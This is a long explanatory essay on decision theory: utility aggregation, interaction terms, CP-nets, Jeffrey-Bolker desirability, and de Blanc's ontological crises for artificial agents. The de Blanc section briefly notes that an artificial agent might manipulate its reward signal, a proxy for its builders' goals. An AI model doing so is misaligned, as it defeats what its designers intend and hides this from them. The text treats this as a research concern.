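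The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because the unit of each person's VNM utility is arbitrary. In Keeney's procedure, each member's utility runs from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, and a benevolent decision-maker uses her own judgment to compare gains between people. Suppose she finds that raising Ann's utility from 0 to 0.5 is as good as raising Ben's from 0 to 1. Then Ann's weight is twice Ben's, and if the weights add up to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3.

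The VNM axioms can also conflict with other conditions on the group's preferences. Suppose Ann's utility for a reward falls by 10% with each year of delay and Ben's falls by 50%. A weighted sum of their utilities does not fall by a constant percentage, so adding the same delay to every option can reverse the group's choice. Mu and colleagues show that if the group must satisfy the axioms and avoid such reversals, it has to copy one member's preferences. If it can violate the independence axiom, it can avoid the reversals and respect unanimous preferences by averaging the members' certainty equivalents for each uncertain delay.

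### Does VNM utility measure how good outcomes are?

Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, but Harsanyi's theorem is about VNM utilities. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the two may differ, and John Weymark later developed the objection. The theorem assumes nothing about how VNM utilities relate to wellbeing. Any increasing function of expected utility, such as its cube, would represent the same preferences, so the axioms give no reason to treat expected utility itself as the measure of wellbeing.

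Suppose Ann and Ben each have a VNM utility of √w, where w is their wellbeing, and their weights are equal. Their utilities add up to 2 if Ann has a wellbeing of 4 and Ben has 0, and also if both have a wellbeing of 1. Harsanyi's sum makes these outcomes equally good, although total wellbeing is twice as high in the first. On this measure of wellbeing, the sum is not utilitarian, because it gives more weight to people who are worse off.

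The philosopher John Broome defended the utilitarian reading in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He starts from what is better for people rather than what they prefer, and argues that "how much better" has no precise meaning until we specify how to weigh differences in good against each other. Choices under uncertainty involve such weighing, because we have to compare a gain if a coin lands heads with a loss if it lands tails. In the example, suppose an even chance of 4 or 0 is as good for Ann as 1 for certain. On Broome's account, the step from 0 to 1 is then as large a gain for her as the step from 1 to 4, so √w is a measure of her wellbeing and w is not.

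This defence is strongest if nothing else gives "how much better" a meaning. But if the years of a life are separable, an additive scale for years also gives the phrase a meaning, without lotteries. The two scales differ for the man who refuses a risky treatment although he thinks each further year is as good as the last. Broome can reply that the amount of good should be whatever counts when we weigh gains against losses. But the additive scale also comes from weighing gains against losses, between the parts of a life instead of between the possible results of a gamble.

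If wellbeing has a scale of its own, utilitarians face a difficult choice. If a group ranks sure outcomes by total wellbeing and also meets Harsanyi's conditions, then total wellbeing and the weighted sum of utilities are both additive value functions for the same ranking. Because such functions are unique up to a positive multiple and added constants, each person's VNM utility must be linear in their wellbeing.

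If people are cautious about their own wellbeing, a utilitarian can't keep all of Harsanyi's conditions. If Ann and Ben each have the utility function √w, where w is wellbeing, each prefers a wellbeing of 1.5 for certain to an even chance of 4 or 0. When one coin toss decides for both, the gamble has an expected total of 4 and the sure option has a total of 3. Someone who maximises expected total wellbeing must therefore choose the gamble, even though Ann and Ben would both refuse it.

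## How can value be modelled when the parts interact?

To a woman who owns no other shoes, a left shoe and a right shoe might each be worth 1 alone, but 20 as a pair. Their separate values add up to 2, so the other 18 comes from having both. If we count that 18 as an interaction term, the value of the pair is still a sum, 1 + 1 + 18.

### Splitting a valuation into terms

We can split any valuation of bundles in this way if the empty bundle has value 0. The term for a single item is its value alone, and the term for any larger bundle is its value minus the terms for all the smaller bundles inside it. Suppose a tin of polish is worth nothing alone and adds nothing to the value of a single shoe, but raises the value of a pair of shoes to 24. The term for all three items is then 24 − (1 + 1 + 18) = 4. Only one number gives the right total at each stage, so the split is unique.

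Interaction terms can also be negative. If one umbrella is worth 10 and two are worth 12, the term for the two together is −8.

Every valuation can be split up like this, so we learn nothing about the agent from the split alone. Even the agent who assigned 7, −3, 7.2 and 0 to one, two, three and four apples has interaction terms. If having no apples is worth 0, her terms are 7 for each apple, −17 for each pair, 37.2 for each set of three and −74.8 for all four. Ten different items make 1,023 non-empty bundles, and the split replaces their values with just as many terms. It becomes informative only when most of the terms are zero. For example, if only single items and pairs have nonzero terms, 55 terms determine all 1,023 values.

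The woman's ranking of sure bundles does not determine the size of her interaction term. She likes each shoe equally and the pair more, but values of 1, 1 and 2 would give the same ranking with no interaction. The term has a definite meaning if the values are VNM utilities. She is then indifferent between one shoe for sure and a 1/20 chance of the pair. An even chance of both shoes or neither is worth 10 to her, while an even chance of the left shoe or the right is worth only 1. The difference of 9 is half the interaction term. An agent who satisfies additive independence cares only about the separate odds of getting each shoe, which are the same in both gambles. That agent is therefore indifferent between the gambles and has an interaction term of 0.

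### Overlapping groups of attributes

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example with two attributes. An agent has a utility of 5 if she is healthy and wealthy, 2 if she is only healthy, 1 if she is only wealthy and 0 if she is neither. She prefers a higher chance of health whether or not she is wealthy, and likewise for wealth. But her utility function has an interaction term of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. If all four outcomes are equally likely, her expected utility is 2. If she instead has an even chance of both or neither, her chances of health and of wealth are unchanged, but her expected utility is 2.5.

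With many attributes, it would help to allow some interactions without allowing all of them. Keeney's formula for attributes that are each utility independent of the rest allows too many, since it has a constant for every combination. Generalized additive independence lets us choose which attributes interact. We sort the attributes into groups, which may overlap, and require the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for each group. Bacchus and Grove prove that this holds if and only if her utility is a sum with one term for each group:

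u = f₁(group 1) + … + fₖ(group k).

Fishburn introduced this model under a different name, and Bacchus and Grove gave it the current one, according to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012). *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out that the model covers everything from utility functions with no structure to plain sums. The condition allows any utility function if one group contains all the attributes, and is the same as additive independence if each attribute has its own group.

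In his lecture notes on *Separability*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz mentions someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Suppose such a man is planning ten evenings. Each glass is worth 3 to him, but he loses 4 whenever he has wine on two evenings in a row. Wine on Monday and Wednesday is worth 6, wine on Monday and Tuesday is worth 2, and wine on all three evenings is worth 9 − 8 = 1. The interacting groups are the nine pairs of neighbouring evenings.

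We can see why his utility is a sum by looking at three evenings. Let x, y and z be his choices for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and let 0 stand for no wine. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of (x, y, z) or (0, y, 0);
- an even chance of (x, y, 0) or (0, y, z).

Both give an even chance of (x, y) or (0, y) for Monday and Tuesday, and an even chance of (y, z) or (y, 0) for Tuesday and Wednesday. If he cares only about the odds for neighbouring evenings, he must be indifferent, and so

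u(x, y, z) = u(x, y, 0) + u(0, y, z) − u(0, y, 0).

The first term depends only on Monday and Tuesday, and the other two only on Tuesday and Wednesday. For wine on all three evenings, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, as before.

Ten evenings allow 1,024 plans, so a full table of utilities has 1,024 entries. A chain of neighbouring pairs needs only nine tables of four entries each, or 36 entries in all. Because the tables overlap, these entries contain only 20 independent numbers: a constant, ten terms for single evenings and nine for neighbouring pairs.

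The sum also makes expected utility easier to calculate, because we don't have to consider the 1,024 plans separately. If the man tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to have wine, he expects five glasses, worth 15. Each of the nine pairs of neighbouring evenings has a 1/4 chance of wine on both, which lowers his expected utility by 1, so his expected utility is 15 − 9 = 6.

The chain allows direct interaction only between neighbouring evenings. A man who wants at most four glasses in total does not fit it, because whether he wants wine on the last evening depends on how much he drank on all the others.

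Bacchus and Grove show how to draw such patterns. We join two attributes with a line if the agent cares how they are correlated even when all the others are fixed. The missing lines then show every case in which two sets of attributes are additively independent once the rest are fixed. Utility is a sum over the groups whose members are all joined to each other and to which no other attribute can be added without breaking this rule. But the drawing can miss some structure. Suppose a manager is choosing staff for a project, and each pair among three candidates works well or badly together, but the trio has no further effect. The lines form a triangle, as they would if the trio did have an effect of its own. Generalized additive independence can distinguish the two cases, because it lets us write utility as a sum over the three pairs.

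### Asking about one group at a time

An analyst who wants to fill in the man's tables can't simply ask him how good each part of the plan is. A glass on Tuesday belongs both to the Monday–Tuesday table and to the Tuesday–Wednesday table. We could put its value of 3 in either table, or split it between them, without changing the value of any plan. Braziunas and Boutilier show that moving value between tables can even reverse the order of the entries in a table. If two combinations have values of 10 and 5 in one table, we can change them to 5 and 10, as long as we make up the difference in a neighbouring table.

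One solution is to choose a default outcome, such as no wine at all, and ask only about whole plans. The formula for three evenings lets us calculate the utility of any plan from plans in which at least one evening is at its default, and Fishburn proved a similar formula for any set of groups. Braziunas and Boutilier describe a procedure by Gonzales and Perny in which the agent compares each of these outcomes with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. But people find it hard to compare complete outcomes that have more than a few attributes.

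Braziunas and Boutilier limit most of the questions to a few attributes. To fill in the table for Thursday and Friday, we fix the evenings that share a group with either of them, Wednesday and Saturday, at no wine. The other six evenings then don't affect his answers, so we can leave them out of the questions. Wine on only one of the two evenings is worth 3 to him, wine on both is worth 2 and no wine is worth 0. He should therefore find wine on both as good as a 2/3 chance of wine on Thursday only and a 1/3 chance of no wine on either. After asking questions like this for each pair, we still need to ask some about whole plans to put the nine tables on a common scale.

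People may struggle to name an exact probability, and a good decision rarely requires every number. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore also consider a system that starts with a probability distribution over the possible utilities and asks the agent only to choose between two gambles. At each step, it asks the question expected to improve the final decision most. They tested it on a problem with 26 attributes and found it fast enough to use in conversation with a person.

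### Preferences without numbers

People often state preferences about one attribute at a time. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that every round table was better than every square one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses statements like this to build a model called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each attribute, the agent says which other attributes affect her preferences about it. She then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of values those other attributes can take, all else being equal. She doesn't have to give numbers or consider gambles.

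In one of their examples, a diner chooses a main course, a soup and a wine.

- He prefers meat to fish as a main course.
- With meat he prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and with fish he prefers vegetable soup.
- With fish soup he prefers white wine to red, and with vegetable soup he prefers red.

These five rankings, one for the main course and two each for soup and wine, almost completely order the eight possible dinners. From best to worst, they are:

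1. meat, fish soup, white wine;
2. meat, fish soup, red wine;
3. meat, vegetable soup, red wine;
4. meat, vegetable soup, white wine, and fish, vegetable soup, red wine, in either order;
5. fish, vegetable soup, white wine;
6. fish, fish soup, white wine;
7. fish, fish soup, red wine.

The two dinners in fourth place are not equally good, but the diner's statements don't determine which he prefers, because one has the better main course and the other has a better match between the courses and the wine.

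We can easily find the best dinner by choosing the main course first, then the soup that goes best with it, then the wine that goes best with the soup. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the same method gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a viewer for medical records that works this way. A physician states how the scans, graphs and notes should appear together, and when a reader enlarges one scan, the program rearranges the rest.

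Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder. To prove that one dinner is better than another, we have to turn the worse one into the better one by changing one attribute at a time, and each change must be an improvement. Suppose the worse dinner is fish, fish soup and white wine, and the better one is meat, fish soup and red wine. Both have fish soup, but switching to red wine while the soup is fish soup would make the dinner worse. We have to switch to vegetable soup, then to red wine, then to meat, and finally back to fish soup. With many attributes, such detours can become very long.

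The difficulty of the comparison depends on how the attributes are connected. Boutilier and colleagues give a fast method for cases where each attribute has two values and depends on at most one other. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete for some more complicated networks without cycles, so no known method is fast in every case. A shop that only needs to list its products in an order consistent with the customer's statements can avoid the problem. For any two products, a quick check finds at least one that can go above the other without contradicting those statements, and these checks are enough to sort the whole list.

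Some preferences can be expressed only by a network with a cycle. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white, so each choice depends on the other. But cycles can also produce contradictions. Suppose someone always prefers trousers that match his jacket, but a jacket that contrasts with his trousers. Four changes, each an improvement, bring him back to the clothes he started with, which implies that the outfit is better than itself.

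Goldsmith and colleagues prove that when cycles are allowed, comparing two outcomes and checking for contradictions are both PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof treats a series of improvements as a plan that leads from one state to another, and planning was already known to be this hard.

The following table compares the models for the ten evenings of wine.

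| Model | Size | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 1,024 utilities | What chance of the best plan, with the worst otherwise, is as good as this plan? |
| Chain of neighbouring pairs | 36 table entries | The same, about two evenings with those on either side fixed |
| Separate score for each evening | 20 table entries | The same, about plans with wine on one evening |
| CP-net in a chain | 19 rankings | After wine on Monday, is it better to have wine on Tuesday or not? |

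The rankings in the last row are the easiest to obtain, but they don't show how much he dislikes having wine twice in a row. If he can't have the plan he likes best, they may not determine which other plan he should choose. They also don't rank lotteries.

### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and so does awareness alone, but that being aware of a beautiful object is very good. He also thought that punishing a crime could make things better overall, although the crime and the pain of the punishment are both bad. If the crime is worth −10 and the pain −3, the two together might be worth −8 instead of −13.

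This is an objection to adding up only the values of the parts, but Moore still used sums. He distinguished the value of something "as a whole" from its value "on the whole", which adds the values of its parts. In the example, the crime and its punishment have a value of 5 as a whole and −8 on the whole. When there are two parts, the value "as a whole" is their interaction term.

Moore assumed that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Dancy, hold that its value can change with its surroundings. On this view, the pain of a deserved punishment might be worth 2 instead of −3, which again gives a total of −8. Someone's preferences between whole situations can't show which account is right, because each situation has the same total value on both. The man's Tuesday glass of wine raised a similar problem, since we could move its value from one table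 to another without affecting any plan.

### When relations count as parts

A defender of additivity can reply that Moore left out some of the parts. If the relation between awareness and the beautiful object is also a part, its value may account for the difference. Schwarz suggests a similar reply for someone who wants the same level of pleasure every day. Her preferences are not separable across days, because how much pleasure she wants tomorrow depends on how much she has today. Schwarz argues that a list of daily pleasures therefore leaves out her basic desire for constancy. If we add constancy to the list as another attribute, her preferences may be additive again.

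The reply is plausible in this case, since wanting constancy is an ordinary desire. But if we can add any relation to the list of parts, additivity no longer rules out any preferences. We could count "having both shoes" as a part worth 18 and do the same for every other bundle, so that each bundle's value would be the sum of its parts whatever the agent preferred.

Additive independence requires a person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same odds. This requirement is trivial if the attributes are "has the left shoe", "has the right shoe" and "has both". The odds of these three determine the odds of all four bundles, so two lotteries that match on every attribute are the same lottery, and the axiom requires only that the person be indifferent between a lottery and itself.

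The new attributes also make separability hard to test. To find out whether she wants the left shoe regardless of everything else, we would have to add it while keeping the other attributes fixed. But if she already has the right shoe, adding the left one also adds the attribute of having both. The theorems of Debreu and Wakker don't apply to such a list because they assume that attributes can vary freely. Bacchus and Grove note that Fishburn's result about lotteries still holds when some combinations are impossible.

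Additivity is a substantial claim if we fix a short list of attributes before looking at the preferences to be explained. The man planning his evenings might claim to care only about the number of glasses and the number of times he has wine on consecutive evenings, with the utility of every plan equal to 3 times the first number minus 4 times the second. These two weights then determine the utilities of all 1,024 plans, and almost any comparison between plans could prove him wrong.

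### Desires about more than local features

One way to keep the list short is to allow only certain kinds of attributes. In *Localism in decision theory*, Schwarz criticises a common version of this restriction, which he calls localism. Under localism, utility may depend only on local features of an outcome, such as how much money the agent ends up with or how happy she is, and not on how the outcome came about or what else she could have chosen. This rules out basic desires for fairness, integrity or a life that fits a certain pattern, so under localism a mother could not value the coin toss that gave Ben a chance of the sweet.

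The philosopher Lara Buchak defends localism in *Risk and Rationality*. She argues that if utility can depend on anything, then for any series of choices we can find utilities and probabilities that make it rational. Decision theory would then place no limits on how people choose, and we couldn't use it to infer their beliefs and desires from their choices. This is much the same worry as the one about additivity.

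Schwarz accepts that decision theory without localism may allow any pattern of choices, but denies that this makes the theory empty. If we know what someone believes and wants, the theory still determines which choices make sense for her. He also doubts that we could work out anyone's beliefs and desires from their choices alone. An investor who wants to earn as much as possible over many years, but takes risks for the thrill, has conflicting desires. Schwarz thinks this conflict explains what is wrong with her choices better than a theory that leaves out both desires because neither is local.

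Schwarz's other objection is that localism rules out the wrong basic desires. It allows a basic desire to own either exactly 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, but not a basic desire for integrity. If we need to restrict basic desires, we could exclude the first desire and allow the second. Schwarz grants that a model based only on money or happiness can be simple and predict behaviour well in some situations. This is a good reason to use a short list of local attributes as an approximation, but not a reason to call people irrational when the approximation fails to describe them.

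### Values that depend on the parts without adding up

Someone who gives up additivity might still hold that the value of a whole depends only on the values of its parts. In symbols, there would be some function F with

v(x ⊕ y) = F(v(x), v(y)).

We can call value compositional if replacing a part with an equally good one never changes the value of the whole. This is analogous to the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. For example, suppose a climbing party is only as strong as its weakest member, so that F, the function that combines the values of the parts, is the minimum. Replacing a climber with an equally strong one leaves the party just as strong, even though its strength isn't the sum of its members' strengths.

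The shoes violate even this weaker condition, because the value of the whole depends on what the parts are and not just on how good they are. Two left shoes are also worth 1 each, but together they might be worth only 2, so F(1, 1) would have to be both 20 and 2. Moore's example raises the same difficulty. A painting and a pebble may be equally worthless when nobody sees them, but looking at the painting is better than looking at the pebble.

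Abbas, in *The Algebra of Utility Inference*, makes the same point about someone who loves classical music and action films but doesn't want both at once. Abbas replaces one of the separate utilities with a conditional one, which measures how good the second attribute is given the first. His derivation is modelled on Richard Cox's argument for the rules of probability. It assumes that three attributes have the same joint utility however we group them, and arrives at

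U(x and y) = U(x) × U(y given x).

Here U(x) is the utility of having level x of the first attribute and the best level of the second. Suppose a company's best combination of revenue and market share has a utility of 1, and moderate revenue with the best market share has a utility of 0.8. If a small market share halves the utility when revenue is moderate, then moderate revenue with a small market share has a utility of 0.4. The formula allows interactions because the factor for market share can change with revenue, so we can't calculate the joint utility from two numbers found separately.

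Aczél's theorem limits how far compositionality can depart from additivity, since F must be addition on some other scale unless it lacks one of the properties the theorem assumes. The minimum lacks one because it is not strictly increasing. For example, making the strongest climber stronger does not help the party. Averaging also falls outside the theorem, and adding something good can make the whole worse when values are averaged.

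### Judging a set alone

People may sometimes average in this way. In 1998, the psychologist Christopher Hsee published an experiment about a clearance sale of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 pieces in good condition: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more good pieces.

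One group saw both sets and said they would pay, on average, about $32 for the larger and $30 for the smaller. Two other groups saw only one set each. Those who saw the larger set said they would pay about $23, and those who saw the smaller said about $33.

If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the average is 1 for the smaller set and 31/40, or 0.775, for the larger. Reducing $33 in that proportion gives about $26, not far from the $23 people offered. But there are other possible explanations. Hsee suggested that people who see only one set find it hard to judge whether 24 or 31 good pieces is a lot, but can easily tell that some pieces are broken. The broken pieces might also have made them suspect that the rest were of poor quality.

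The lower offers also probably don't show what the larger set was worth to people. A buyer could throw the broken pieces away and keep 31 good ones, and those who saw both sets seem to have noticed this. The separate offers imply that the cups and saucers reduced the set's value by about $10, whereas the joint offers imply that they increased it by about $2. Even the sign of an interaction can therefore depend on whether we ask people about a whole alone or next to its parts.

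## What happens to value when outcomes are described more finely or in new terms?

People rarely think about outcomes in full detail. A woman who hopes to get a job may not have considered which job, or what her boss would be like. If she divides "getting a job" into more specific outcomes, she may value some of them more than others.

### The value of "A or B"

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which value belongs to propositions, such as "I get a job", and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, presents the theory to economists. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

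V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Jeffrey called this kind of value desirability. It measures how good it would be if the proposition were true, given everything the agent believes.

Suppose the woman has applied for a nearby job and a distant one, and will get at most one of them. She gives each a probability of 1/4. The nearby job has a value of 4, the distant job 0, and no job −2. "I get a job" then has a value of (¼ × 4 + ¼ × 0)/½ = 2. (If she could choose between two offers, she would take the nearby job and have 4, but that is a different "or".)

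Suppose a friend tells her that the distant employer is three times as likely to hire her as the nearby one. The value of "I get a job" falls to ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 0 = 1, although her opinion of each job hasn't changed. So the value of a coarse outcome depends on beliefs as well as desires.

The value of a broad description does not determine the values of the finer descriptions it covers. Suppose "I get a job" is worth 2, and the job is equally likely to be nearby or far away. The nearby and distant jobs could then be worth 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 100 and −96. If the nearby job is worth 4 and is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, those two possibilities could be worth 7 and 1. The values in each split must average, weighted by probability, to the value of what was split. We must also get the same total whether we divide the jobs first by location or first by length of contract. But any values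 for the finest descriptions meet these requirements, so similar jobs need not have similar values under the formula.

Bolker's axioms assume that we can always split a proposition further, however detailed it is. Broome illustrates this with "a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had used as an example of a consequence. The swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how probable these are. Broome grants that complete possible worlds might still be outcomes in the full sense, with values that don't depend on any probabilities, but Bolker's axioms leave them out.

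### What the axioms require

The agent must rank all propositions except the impossible one, and the ranking must be continuous in a certain sense. Bolker adds two axioms about propositions that cannot be true together.

- Averaging: if she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them, and if she finds A and B equally good, "A or B" is just as good.
- Impartiality: if A and B are equally good, and "A or C" is as good as "B or C" for some C that is not as good as A, then the same holds for every other proposition in place of C.

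The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two things are equally probable. Suppose the woman finds a job at a bakery as good as a job at a café, and a lottery win better than either. If the bakery job is more probable than the café job, "bakery or lottery win" is worse news than "café or lottery win", because it is more likely to mean only a job. If she is indifferent between these two prospects, the jobs must be equally probable. The axiom requires the result of the test to be the same whatever we use in place of the lottery win.

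As Broome notes, averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom of VNM theory, which covers mixtures with any probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent gives them, which avoids some strange questions. In VNM theory, she may have to rank a gamble in which tomorrow is sunny if a coin lands heads, although she knows that coins don't control the weather.

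The cost is that her preferences determine less about her. The following table shows two ways to assign probabilities and values to her prospects.

| Prospect | Probability (first) | Value (first) | Probability (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby job | 1/4 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Nearby or distant job | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 | 1⅓ |
| Distant job | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Nearby job or none | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
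| Distant job or none | 3/4 | −1⅓ | 1/2 | −2 |
| No job | 1/2 | −2 | 1/4 | −4 |

Both assignments satisfy the averaging formula and rank the prospects in the same order. But the step from the distant job to the nearby one is twice as large as the step from no job to the distant one in the first assignment, and half as large in the second. In VNM theory, we could distinguish them by offering her a choice between the distant job for certain and a fair coin toss between the nearby job and none. She would take the toss only if she had the first set of values. This test works because VNM theory takes the coin's probabilities as given, whereas Jeffrey's theory has to infer all probabilities from preferences.

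We can derive the second assignment by first multiplying each prospect's probability by its value. The products are 1 for the nearby job, 0 for the distant job and −1 for no job. By the averaging formula, the product for "A or B" is the sum of the products for A and B, so the products add just as probabilities do. Adding a quarter of each product to the old probability therefore gives new probabilities, which still sum to 1 because the products sum to 0. Dividing each product by the new probability gives the new value, V/(1 + V/4), where V is the old value. This increases with V, so the order stays the same.

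Any new scale has the form (aV + b)/(cV + d), a fractional linear transformation. VNM theory allows only those with c = 0. If the values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 here too, because any other choice would make some probabilities negative.

The two assignments even differ on whether the nearby job is more probable than no job. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* why some such difference is inevitable. When every proposition can be split further, two probability functions that order all propositions the same way are identical, so two different functions must order some pair differently.

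Philosophers have a separate objection to using desirability to make decisions. Suppose a man believes that people who phone their doctor are usually ill. "I phone my doctor" is then bad news, even if phoning would do him good, because its desirability takes into account the illness that the call is evidence of. Broome thinks such objections may succeed against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of how good things are.

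### Doing without complete worlds

Jeffrey's theory lets an agent value "I get a job" without first valuing every complete world in which she gets one. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) takes this as a reason to give up what he calls reductive utility, which holds that a rational agent has a utility function that assigns a number to each world, where a world is a full physical configuration of the universe. The view also requires that a computer given the full description of a world could calculate its number to any desired accuracy.

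If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers to start from whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The agent then assigns values directly to events, and these values must satisfy the averaging formula. A world would be an event that settles every question, and there may be no such events.

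In Demski's main example, a world is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. If she never presses it, a program that checks the days one by one will never finish, because no finite number of days can show that she won't press it later. So no program can calculate this utility function, and reductive utility rules it out.

An agent who values events needs only a probability that she will ever press the button. Suppose she assigns a probability of 3/8 to pressing it on the first day, 3/16 to pressing it on the second, and so on, halving each day, which leaves 1/4 for never pressing it. Her expected utility is ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that she ever presses it falls to 3/5 and her expected utility to 2. After a second day without a press, the probability is 3/7 and her expected utility is about −1.4. Each update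 is easy, and since pressing the button guarantees 10, she should press it now.

Demski would go further and replace Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and other claims. An agent could then revise her expectations however she liked, as long as nobody could exploit them too easily with a series of bets. He acknowledges that if delay brought some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever, always expecting to press it later.

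A later review of Demski's essay agrees that utility functions over physical worlds are a problem, since the agent would have to change them whenever physics advanced. But it argues that Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because the theory does not specify the language of the propositions or how observations should change their values. The reviewer also thinks an agent can keep her utility function as physics advances if she defines it in everyday terms, such as people and their welfare, and treats microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave.

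In the discussion, Demski accepted this as one way to avoid making utility depend on microscopic details, but he doubted that any one set of terms could capture what people value. In his example, an economist and a hippie describe the world in terms of largely different things, and someone who sees value in both views might never finish the philosophical work of reconciling them. The reviewer replied that people's preferences are only partly coherent, so there is no reason to expect principles of rationality to reconcile the two views.

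The button example also drew objections. In the reviewer's counterexample, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts at step n. We can calculate the probability of a press by any given day, but the probability that a press ever happens is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate. An agent who values events directly would therefore also depend on a number that can't be calculated. Even when the probabilities are easy to calculate, such preferences may have no best option. If pressing on day n were worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing were worth −10, pressing on any day would be worse than pressing a day later, and never pressing would be worst of all. Demski replied that he wanted a theory broad enough to include preferences that people might really have, and that an agent without a best option could aim to keep her losses within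 a limit.

Another commenter thought Demski had chosen a bad description, because if only the button matters, two outcomes are enough, "pressed" and "never pressed", and their utilities are trivial to calculate. Demski answered that the agent observes one day at a time, so two outcomes can't represent what she sees. This moves the difficulty from the utilities to the probabilities, where both sides still face it. He also conceded that his essay was less a case against utility functions than an argument that one particular view of them has a plausible alternative. Any agent with probabilities and utilities over worlds fits Jeffrey's averaging formula if we take the value of each event to be her expected utility given that event.

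### Carrying utilities over to a new model

An agent may also find that her old descriptions were wrong, in which case splitting them is not enough. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an artificial agent whose model of the world is classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If they replace the model with a quantum one, which may not refer to atoms at all, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. They could instead define utility by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the agent might manipulate.

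He proposes to translate the utility function instead. Each model has a finite number of states. It gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations are the same in both models. The translation is a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to:

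u_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) · u_old(t),

where the sum covers every old state t.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the closest match between the structures of the two models, ignoring how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should pair up their states exactly.

1. Introduce a second map from old states back to new ones.
2. For each new state and action, translate the state into the old model, predict the result of the action there, and translate the prediction back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
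3. Do the same starting from the old model, and also compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.
4. Measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as one gives less probability to what the other expects. Choose the two maps that make the total as small as possible.

de Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that there are five squares. The best maps found in ten runs match the two ends to each other, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square maps to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The right end keeps its utility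 of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

The match between the models is far from perfect, though. If the agent is in the middle of the five squares and moves right, it will certainly reach the fourth. But if we use de Blanc's maps to predict this through the old model, the fourth square gets a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%.

The method is also arbitrary in several ways, and de Blanc himself calls it ad hoc. The search starts from random maps and improves them in small steps, and different runs ended with different answers. Nothing justifies weighting the mismatches equally when adding them up, or measuring them by this divergence rather than another. The method covers only models with finitely many states, and is too slow when there are many.

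The method chooses the translation that makes the best predictions, which may not preserve what mattered. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square. In the new one they are different squares, and de Blanc admits that the second reading is just about plausible. The method favours the first because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the old goal had been the second square, the new middle square would get a utility of about 0.5 because it is hard to match, not because anyone thought it half as good.

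de Blanc's formula and Jeffrey's both take averages, but in opposite directions. Jeffrey calculates the value of a coarse outcome from the values of its parts. de Blanc gives a new state the average value of the old states it resembles. If an agent valued "I get a job" at 2 and a new model split it into two jobs, a map that sent both back to "I get a job" would give each of them 2. Jeffrey's formula allows this but doesn't require it, and an agent who cares about commuting would not want it.

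### One utility function for each menu

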